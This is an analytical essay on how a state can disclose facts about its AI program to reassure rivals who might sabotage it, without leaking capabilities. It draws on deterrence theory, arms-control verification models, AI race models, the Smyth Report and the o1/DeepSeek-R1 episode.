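# What a state can reveal about its AI program without losing its lead

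## Why a state would reveal anything about its AI program

A national AI program is the advanced artificial intelligence (AI) development that a state runs, funds or can direct, including the work of private laboratories under its jurisdiction. Governments keep such programs secret because they have commercial and military value and competitors would like to copy them. But governments also have a reason to disclose part of a program, because a rival that expects it to produce a decisive advantage may decide to destroy it first. A government that does not expect such an advantage would want to prove this before the rival acts, but the information needed to prove it may also help the rival catch up, steal the technology or target the program. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off. Most of the writing on it concerns the United States and China.

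### What a program consists of

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means computers process huge quantities of text, code and images and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. One continuous computation of this kind is called a training run. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights has the finished product.

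Training takes compute, meaning very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that need their own power and cooling. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI released in 2023. It estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. R1 used roughly a fifth as much compute but scores higher on Epoch's index of general capability (139 against 126). Better methods and better data must account for most of the difference. A developer's unpublished methods, known as algorithmic secrets, are hard to protect because engineers who change jobs take them along. Skilled people, who are scarce, are therefore also part of a program.

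Private companies do most of the AI work in both the United States and China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese models that have challenged American ones come from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Chinese state is closer to its companies than the American state is. Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), describes a few big private laboratories leading in the United States, and a broad mix of companies, universities and state-backed programmes in China. Still, either government would often have to get the facts from a company before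 it could reveal them, and the company may have its own reasons to keep quiet.

### How close the two countries are

China trails the AI frontier by a little over half a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out that June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That is a gap of six months, though the gap in cyber capabilities is only four. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

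The gap can look trivial in percentages. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis in which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A gap of two points may still represent months of progress, because strong models can bunch together near the top of a test. On another index, in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article predicts that chip restrictions and new defences against copying could stretch the gap to nine months. Sources disagree about whether the gap has been growing. CAISI saw it widen in the spring, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed to an independent index on which it had stayed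 roughly constant.

All these comparisons use models that companies have released. A worried government will think mostly about the ones they have not.

### Why a rival might attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of the danger. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and with what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. In their example, 10,000 copies of one system each work at a hundred times human pace. Even if this sped progress up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

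A rival has reason to fear the leading state's AI system whether or not that state can control it, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would leave everyone else at the leader's mercy. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that a major power will not wait to see which happens. It can start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or quietly spoil a training run. It can then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, then to missile strikes, and in the extreme case to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think the leader can do little to prevent this. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers would still get in.

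A state that seeks dominance should therefore expect rivals to disable its project before it is finished. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The parallel is loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, which is hard to miss, while MAIM threatens a preventive attack, meaning sabotage or force used now for fear of what a program will be able to do later. A government would launch such an attack based on its estimate of another's progress, which could be wrong.

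Some specialists doubt that winning the race matters so much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would give a state limited leverage over a nuclear-armed opponent, because nobody can safely invade one. If he is right, states have less reason to fear losing, but the fear itself could still be destabilizing. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right.

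Mueller also suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first, then copy the result and put it to better use. A government with that plan would prioritize espionage and find an attack counterproductive. Washington would then gain little by reassuring Beijing, which would mainly search any disclosures for things to copy. The value of reassurance depends on how tempted the rival was to attack, which outsiders can only guess.

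Hendrycks and colleagues want to pair the threat of sabotage with ways for rivals to tell a destabilizing project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. They expect the threat to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which used unarmed overflights to show that neither side was hiding missile deployments. They also imagine AI systems that would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the state is complying, though they call this idea speculative.

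A threat deters only if the state that makes it can tell when a rival has crossed the line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, objects that the argument for deterrence is circular, because states need transparency to make the threat but are supposed to get that transparency by making it. If a state volunteers the information, its rivals have the transparency without having to make the threat first.

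### Whether rivals can see well enough

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) identifies the same weakness. States that attack based on what they observe can make two kinds of mistake. The first is to attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is surging ahead and begins sabotage, when China was in fact preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The second is to miss a dangerous project. American intelligence might never hear of a powerful new model architecture, for example, and by the time anyone reacts, the other side has won.

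Arnold has four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- **Poor proxies.** Chips, compute and data centres are what outsiders can most easily track, but new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 is his case in point. It cost considerably less than American frontier models, and it surprised senior US policymakers.
- **Speed.** Progress may come in bursts that outrun any intelligence service. A government that picks up an ambiguous sign of a breakthrough must then choose between waiting for clarity and striking at once, and it knows that its rival faces the same choice.
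- **Dispersal.** He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models (a looser count than Gul's three), some of them spread over many sites, with more in Europe. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate.
- **Espionage.** Spying to see how far a rival has got looks much like spying to steal its methods. The rival responds with more secrecy, and perhaps with false reports that understate its progress.

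Disclosure helps more with one of the two mistakes than with the other. A government whose chips have an innocent use, such as running a cloud service, can show that use, and its rivals may become less alarmed. But nothing it says about its chips can rule out an unknown architecture, and a rival that understands this will discount what it says.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered Arnold and other critics in September, in the magazine that had published Arnold and that Hendrycks edits. They grant that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that states in any race for superintelligence would face both problems, and be just as frightened, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say the proposal adds remedies, including agreed escalation ladders, talks about red lines, and verification. On the objection about speed,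 they reply that in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it.

This seems right about why states can't see each other's AI programs clearly, but it does not help them see more. Verification would, but Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe the work on how to implement it as early, though promising. Until it exists, Arnold's two mistakes remain possible, and they are a bigger problem for a theory that relies on preventive attack than for most others.

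They also remark in passing that security at most laboratories is so lax that well-resourced states can get their information. This reduces how much a government gives away by disclosing it. If a foreign intelligence service already reads a company's internal messages, publishing what they contain reveals little. A disclosure gives away only what the rival didn't already know, and the rival knows a fair amount, if only because satellite pictures show where the large data centres are.

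### What a state stands to lose

A state's lead in AI has three parts, and the state can lose any one of them without losing the others.

The lead in time is the number of months a rival would need to reach the state's present level. It can shrink even if the state keeps every secret. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer that does this gains some of the original model's ability without seeing its weights or learning how they were produced.

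A state can keep its lead, at least for a time, after its methods become known. Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases because it could not get enough advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. A stolen training method would let such a company do more with the chips it has, but would not get it any more of them.

Safety from theft and attack is another separate concern, because some details that would not help a rival train a model would help a saboteur or a spy. A saboteur could use the layout of a data centre's cooling system to decide where to attack, and a spy could use a list of the employees who can reach the weights to decide whom to target.

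Disclosing a fact may do a state no harm in two of these respects and great harm in the third, so a single label such as "sensitive" is a poor guide to whether to release it. Disclosure can also reassure a rival by making it think the program is less likely to threaten it soon. A government that hopes to head off a preventive attack has to work out which facts would reassure the rival enough to outweigh the harm of disclosing them.

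## How a disclosed fact reassures a rival, and when it alarms instead

A rival that fears a state's AI program has at least a rough estimate of how likely the program is to produce a decisive advantage soon. When the state discloses a fact, the rival should ask how likely that fact would be if the program were racing for such an advantage, and how likely if the program were restrained. The more the two answers differ, the further the rival should revise its estimate. It then weighs the remaining danger against the drawbacks of attacking.

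### A worked example

Suppose the rival thinks the state has a 20% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The rival would lose 100 units if that happened, and 15 units if it launched a preventive attack, which would certainly work. If it waits, its expected loss is 20% of 100, or 20 units. That is more than 15, so the rival attacks.

Now suppose that before the attack the state reveals a fact that would come to light 80% of the time if its program were restrained and 20% of the time if it were racing. In a hundred situations where a rival has this same fear, the program is racing in twenty, and the fact comes to light in four of those. The program is restrained in the other eighty, and the fact comes to light in sixty-four. The program is therefore racing in only four of the sixty-eight situations where the fact comes to light, so a rival that has seen the fact lowers its estimate of the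 chance of racing to about 6%. Waiting now has an expected loss of about 6, and the rival holds off.

The disclosed fact reassured the rival because a restrained program was four times as likely as a racing one to produce it. Announcing that the program is peaceful would have left the rival's estimate at 20%, and the rival would still have attacked, because the state would make that announcement in either case.

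This rival holds off once its estimate drops below 15%, so a fact only about 1.4 times as likely from a restrained program would be enough. A more frightened rival is harder to reassure. If it had started at 50%, a fact four times as likely from a restrained program would have lowered its estimate only to 20%, and it would still have attacked. Higher stakes also make a rival harder to reassure. A government that expects to lose 1,000 rather than 100 will attack at any estimate above 1.5%, and starting from 20% it would need a fact more than sixteen times as likely from a restrained program. A government that shares the fears of Hendrycks and his co-authors will therefore want very strong evidence.

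An accurate disclosure can also raise a rival's estimate that the state is racing. Suppose a calmer rival starts at 10% and therefore does not plan to attack. The state publishes the number of advanced chips it owns, hoping to earn trust. But the number is higher than the rival had thought, and a racing program is twice as likely as a restrained one to have that many. The rival's estimate rises to about 18%, and it attacks.

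Disclosed facts can also change how much a rival would lose by attacking. Suppose the inspections that produced the reassuring fact in the first example also showed the rival where the program was vulnerable, reducing that loss from 15 to 5. The rival now thinks the danger is only 6%, but 6 exceeds 5, so it attacks a program it believes is probably harmless.

Real governments rarely put numbers on these things, and a real attack might fail or start a war. Still, the example shows what a disclosure has to achieve and why sincerity alone is not enough.

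### What makes a disclosure credible

A claim reassures a rival only if a racing state would have trouble making it. The most direct way to ensure this is to let the rival check. Suppose a racing state would always claim to be restrained, and inspectors would catch the lie three times in four. Since a true claim always survives inspection, it is four times as likely to survive as a false one, which gives the factor of four in the example. With the original stakes, the rival would have held off even if inspectors caught only about 30% of lies, but with stakes of 1,000, inspectors would have to catch about 94%.

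A rival cannot inspect a state's intentions, but the state can make them credible by doing something that would set it back if it were lying. It might hand half of its best chips to universities for a year. A state that was racing would lose half its capacity, while a restrained one would lose little that it wanted. The rival has to know roughly how much the state is giving up, though, because a state with plenty of spare chips could make the same gesture and race anyway.

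A fact can be true and verified and still fail to reassure a rival. If a state opens ten data centres to inspectors and they find nothing alarming, the rival will wonder about an eleventh, because a state racing to get ahead could have shown the same ten. Facts also go out of date, so inspectors who establish what a program was doing in March may know little about what it is doing in September.

### Why checking is often unacceptable

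*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) studies this problem for weapons in general. It starts from the puzzle that states rarely agree to arm less, even though arming is expensive and both sides could usually gain from an agreement. The standard explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond with anything from counter-arming to limited strikes or invasion. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. Monitoring never raises a false alarm, but it can miss real arming, though less often when the state is open. They extend earlier models by letting openness also affect how each side would fare in a conflict, because inspectors may learn where to strike or whom to recruit.

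A deal must then satisfy two requirements. The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of openness, at which the other side is likely enough to detect cheating that cheating is not worthwhile. The security requirement sets a maximum, above which openness would give the other side such a military advantage that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, and both states end up in an arms race or a war that neither wanted. If openness had no effect on conflict, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the state could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

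The minimum rises when a state could arm quickly, when success would greatly shift the balance of power, and when the weapon looks like something civilian. AI meets the first two conditions if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about its speed and stakes, and it meets the third because the same chips can also run consumer services. The maximum falls when the places to be inspected hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a state that has a free press and civilian-owned sites with one where the government controls the press and the military runs the sites, and the second has more to lose from the same inspection. By that reasoning, China would have more to lose from inspections than the United States would, although an AI laboratory in either country holds many secrets the other wants.

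Iraq between the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion is their clearest case. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Because Iraq had hidden much of its earlier nuclear and biological work, the United States could not confirm the suspension from outside and demanded inspections. Inspectors had to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them, and Washington was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

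Saddam discussed the danger with his officials on tapes that were later captured. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In the terms of the worked example, they thought an armed Iraq was much more likely to refuse inspections than a disarmed one. But Saddam had good reason to refuse whether or not he had weapons, so they should have treated his refusals as weak evidence. Some American analysts pointed this out at the time.

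Other scholars have argued that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have watched every plausible site, and that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did so at modest cost. Their reply is persuasive about Iraq, where the inspectors were looking for facilities and materials. It's less clear that any number of inspectors could rule out an unpublished training method, which might exist only in a few engineers' heads.

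Some states keep secrets to hide weakness. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Proof that an AI program is weak would reassure a rival that fears attack or domination, but an opportunistic rival would learn that it has little to fear.

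The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on a level of inspection for the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round they asked for access to a single production facility, and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

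### Better monitoring is also better spying

The missile sensor might suggest that technology will gradually solve the problem. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that it could equally make things worse, because a tool that is better at detecting violations is usually better at collecting everything else. She identifies three effects to look for in any new technology:

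- **Unilateral monitoring.** A satellite that sees more from outside helps, because its owner needs nobody's consent and the watched state gives away nothing new by signing an agreement.
- **Demonstrable control.** A tool used on the inspected state's territory helps if both sides can limit what it records and the inspected state can confirm that the limit holds. To show this, the inspecting state may have to explain how its tool works, which it may not want to do.
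- **Concealment.** Technology that helps a state hide things raises the amount of openness that others demand, and so raises the cost to security.

Her examples are small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing, and she is fairly pessimistic about them. If the fact that proves compliance is the location of a military base, even a perfectly controlled instrument cannot reveal it without giving the other side a target. The same would be true of a data centre. Where the sensitive information is only incidental to the proof, narrower instruments or cryptography may be able to prove compliance without revealing it.

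### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

Besides attacking or waiting, the rival might race harder and take less care, which matters if careless development can cause a disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to examine how information affects this risk, and its result counts against disclosure.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If it works, the winner gets 1, and each loser gets 1 minus its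 "enmity" towards the winner. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

The teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. A team that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, but the cut adds to the risk of disaster whenever that team wins. A team that knows only its own capability will cut safety if that capability is low. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins and sets its safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and disaster follows nine times in ten. With the same enmity and a lead of 1 or more, it chooses complete safety.

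For two teams, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but a government can hardly avoid knowing about its own program. Its realistic choice is between the lower two rows, keeping its capabilities secret or publishing them. Publishing raises the risk between bitter enemies but lowers it in the second column, where the teams mind losing less and safety precautions do more to reduce their chances of winning.

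Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, which has two states, a higher score only improves the odds. If the states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If the first state leads by 0.5, it wins about 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and over 99% of the time when *m* is 10. Armstrong and his co-authors describe the extreme case, in which *m* is infinite.

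States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. They quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

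It's hard to say how decisive a lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to matter most when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and less when developers must search for an idea that works. Training larger versions of current models looks like iteration, but the success of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that new ideas still matter a lot.

A wide gap does not always calm the side that is behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard will hold back a risky technology until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who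 were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing a game are weak evidence about governments, but the result suggests caution about telling a rival how far behind it is.

Enmity is a factor in most of these results and, unlike the technology, competitors can change it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms take more care, and they rarely want to withdraw it once everyone's capabilities are known. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries, whose disclosure it would otherwise count as a leak, in exchange for the laggard's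 agreement not to pursue one kind of technology.

### Watching a rival slow down

In Armstrong's model and in Emery-Xu's, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what the other does. In two papers by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, competitors can watch each other and respond over time. Both papers are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

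*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they decide, irreversibly, to stop. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop too. If the rival finds out late, the firm that stopped loses ground while the rival's continued work could still cause a disaster. Beyond a certain average delay, it can be rational for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain.

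Faster detection therefore helps, but not every improvement does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop at once or both may race forever, and a modest improvement in detection can eliminate the outcome in which both stop. Each firm loses little by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Both stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

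Their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can speed up and slow down as they like. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the danger begins when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. Firms keep new models hidden for some time before release, and a firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe pace. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the delay is six months, the racing firm is ahead by three months of full-speed work before anyone notices.

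Whether a delay in seeing each other's progress ruins cooperation depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk is low, the firms race even if they see each other's work promptly. If it's high enough, they can keep to the safe pace however long the delay. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if hidden progress comes to light soon enough, so disclosure can make a difference. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms to shorten the delay. This would make restraint possible but not guaranteed, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium for any delay.

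### Learning that the goal is within reach

A rival may also learn something about the technology from a disclosure about one program. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause or race to superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each considers the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure it is that anyone can build superintelligence. Greater certainty encourages racing, because the leader becomes confident and the laggard desperate. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational under more conditions, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed.

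The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but its point about certainty does not depend on their view of a moratorium. A state that publishes a striking result to show it has nothing to hide may convince its rival that the prize is real.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

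Much of the disagreement among these models comes from what competitors learn about each other. Armstrong and Emery-Xu let them learn how capable the other side is, while Fudenberg and Koh let them learn whether it is still advancing. A state has a reason to hurry if it finds its rival close behind, but if it sees the rival slow down, it has a reason to slow down too, provided it fears a disaster and would notice quickly if the rival sped up again.

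None of the race models lets a frightened competitor attack, and Coe and Vaynman leave out the risk of an accident that harms both sides. A government has to consider both risks, and a disclosure that lowers one can raise the other. Suppose a leading state proves that its best unreleased model is no better than the one it already sells. A rival that was considering an attack sees less danger and may hold off. But it also learns that it is less far behind than it had feared. If small leads decide the race and second place looks almost as bad as disaster, the rival will cut safety to get ahead. It has less reason to do so if luck plays a large part or if it could live with losing.

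The leading state could also show that it had slowed its development, and let the rival see within weeks if the work sped up again. A rival that took the risk of disaster seriously might then slow down too, but one that thought the risk small would use the time to catch up.

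## How a disclosed fact helps a rival catch up or attack

A government that has found a reassuring fact still has to ask how else a rival could use it. A leak is anything new the rival learns from a disclosure that helps it catch up, steal or attack. Leaks happen in four ways, and a precaution against one may not prevent the others.

### Four routes

Some facts are methods that a rival can use as soon as it reads them. For example, researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when prompted to "think step by step". Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this example to show why testing methods can be sensitive. To find out the most a model can do, testers look for ways to improve its performance, and anyone who learns these can get the same improvement from another model. A state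 that publishes a test score reveals little about such methods, but it may give rivals a working technique if it also explains how it got the score.

Other facts reveal only that something can be done. This helps a rival because most research involves choosing among approaches that may fail, and people are reluctant to spend heavily on the wrong one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory makes a breakthrough and others, now sure that they can do it too, work hard to reproduce it. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public. Learning that an approach fails also helps, because the rival can stop spending money on it.

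Facts that are harmless alone can also be revealing when combined. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had compiled it from public sources, but the judge still granted a temporary injunction.

A rival can combine disclosed facts with the many public traces that AI programs leave. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement under which laboratories supply records of their chip use. Even if the records contained only totals, a series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could compare them with power consumption, satellite images and job advertisements to estimate when the next model is due. It could also compare a compute figure with the resulting model's capabilities to gauge how efficient the developer's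 methods are.

Finally, a fact can show a rival where or when to steal or attack, even if it isn't about AI. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors counting chips may notice which security systems protect the chips. Daley adds that monitors could learn which data centres support national-security work and where the bottlenecks are. Both facts would be useful to a saboteur who expected only one chance.

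### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it, to write the account in 1944, and it became known as the Smyth Report. Smyth thought citizens could not judge nuclear policy without the facts, while Groves wanted to mark the limit of what anyone could discuss. Scientists were free to repeat whatever was in the report, but Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who disclosed more faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

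Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked from written rules. A piece of information had to be important for understanding the project, or of real scientific interest and use to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists already knew it.
- They could deduce or guess it from what they knew, together with the fact that the project had succeeded.
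- It had no real bearing on the production of bombs.
- Fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

These conditions are a rough way to estimate how much work publication would save a foreign program. The condition about deduction is based on the assumption that the most valuable fact was already public. After Hiroshima, every physicist in the world knew that a bomb was possible, and censorship could no longer hide it.

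The Smyth Report left out the work on designing the weapon itself, the metallurgy of plutonium, and some of the chemistry. Groves thought the details were the real secrets. He expected the broad picture, such as which ways of producing bomb material had worked, to come out in the newspapers anyway. Some critics thought the broad picture was the more important secret, because it would keep a country from starting in the wrong direction, while the details could be discovered in the course of building a bomb.

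The critics of publishing the Smyth Report had a point. By mid-November 1945 the Soviet Union had typeset a Russian translation, and in January 1946 it printed about 30,000 copies. Many were for scientists and engineers in the Soviet bomb project, who sometimes consulted the report when they ran into an obstacle. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear program, later called the report invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because it showed which approaches could succeed.

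Some products of nuclear fission absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction in a reactor, an effect called poisoning. The Army's first printing of the Smyth Report, about a thousand copies, mentioned that unforeseen poisoning had very nearly prevented the plutonium reactors at Hanford from operating. Groves had considered this a borderline secret, and he removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators used the Princeton edition as their main text, yet their translation contains the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had studied the report in great detail, and that the poisoning problem was no longer a secret.

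Anyone who compared the editions could see which sentence the Americans regretted publishing. Historians of the bomb take a slightly stronger lesson from this story, that hiding something draws attention to it. The evidence doesn't fully support that lesson, because the British government's 1945 edition also kept the sentence, and the translators could have found it there without the Army's printing. The restored sentence also doesn't prove that Soviet engineers designed their reactors any differently.

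It is still debatable whether the United States should have published the report. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called it a serious breach of security in 1947. Dwight Eisenhower complained in 1952 that it gave the exact locations of the plants that made the bomb's materials, which would help an enemy attack the plants more than it would help scientists build a bomb. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed when he first read the text, but came to believe that such a report might be necessary to protect the essential facts. Goldschmidt agreed, because he thought total silence would have made people hungry for information and led to careless leaks. On this view, perfect secrecy is impossible, so a government should compare a disclosure with what would come out anyway. That is a good defence of publishing the basic physics, but it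 hardly justifies publishing the locations of the plants.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI announced that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results, and that the model's answers improved when it had longer to think. The company showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and did not publish the training recipe. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and let anyone download the weights.

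R1 was not quite as good as o1. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, put it 12.1 points behind on a set of tests they chose themselves. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, about eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of its figure for o1, though it describes the o1 figure as a speculative guess. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. Epoch AI puts V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so turning it into a reasoning model would have taken less than a fifth of R1's total. A laboratory that already had a strong general model could apparently add reasoning with a modest amount of extra compute.

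DeepSeek and everyone else learned from OpenAI's disclosure that reasoning models worked, but OpenAI had not published a method they could copy. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. The idea was already circulating before the disclosure, however. Cloutier and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI paper on rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning, and the company's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown, as public signs of its plans. They write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer.

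Four months is a short time to try out approaches and then train a finished model, so DeepSeek may well have been working on reasoning before September. Nobody outside the company can say how much later R1 would have arrived without o1. Most likely, DeepSeek learned from o1 which of several promising ideas deserved its scarce compute, and worked out most of the method itself. OpenAI could hardly have avoided revealing that much, because customers can't use a reasoning model without finding out that it works.

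### What the rival knows already, and what it will soon find out

Both cases look less like leaks given what the rival already knew. Spies had passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union during the war, and DeepSeek's engineers could read the same research papers as everyone else.

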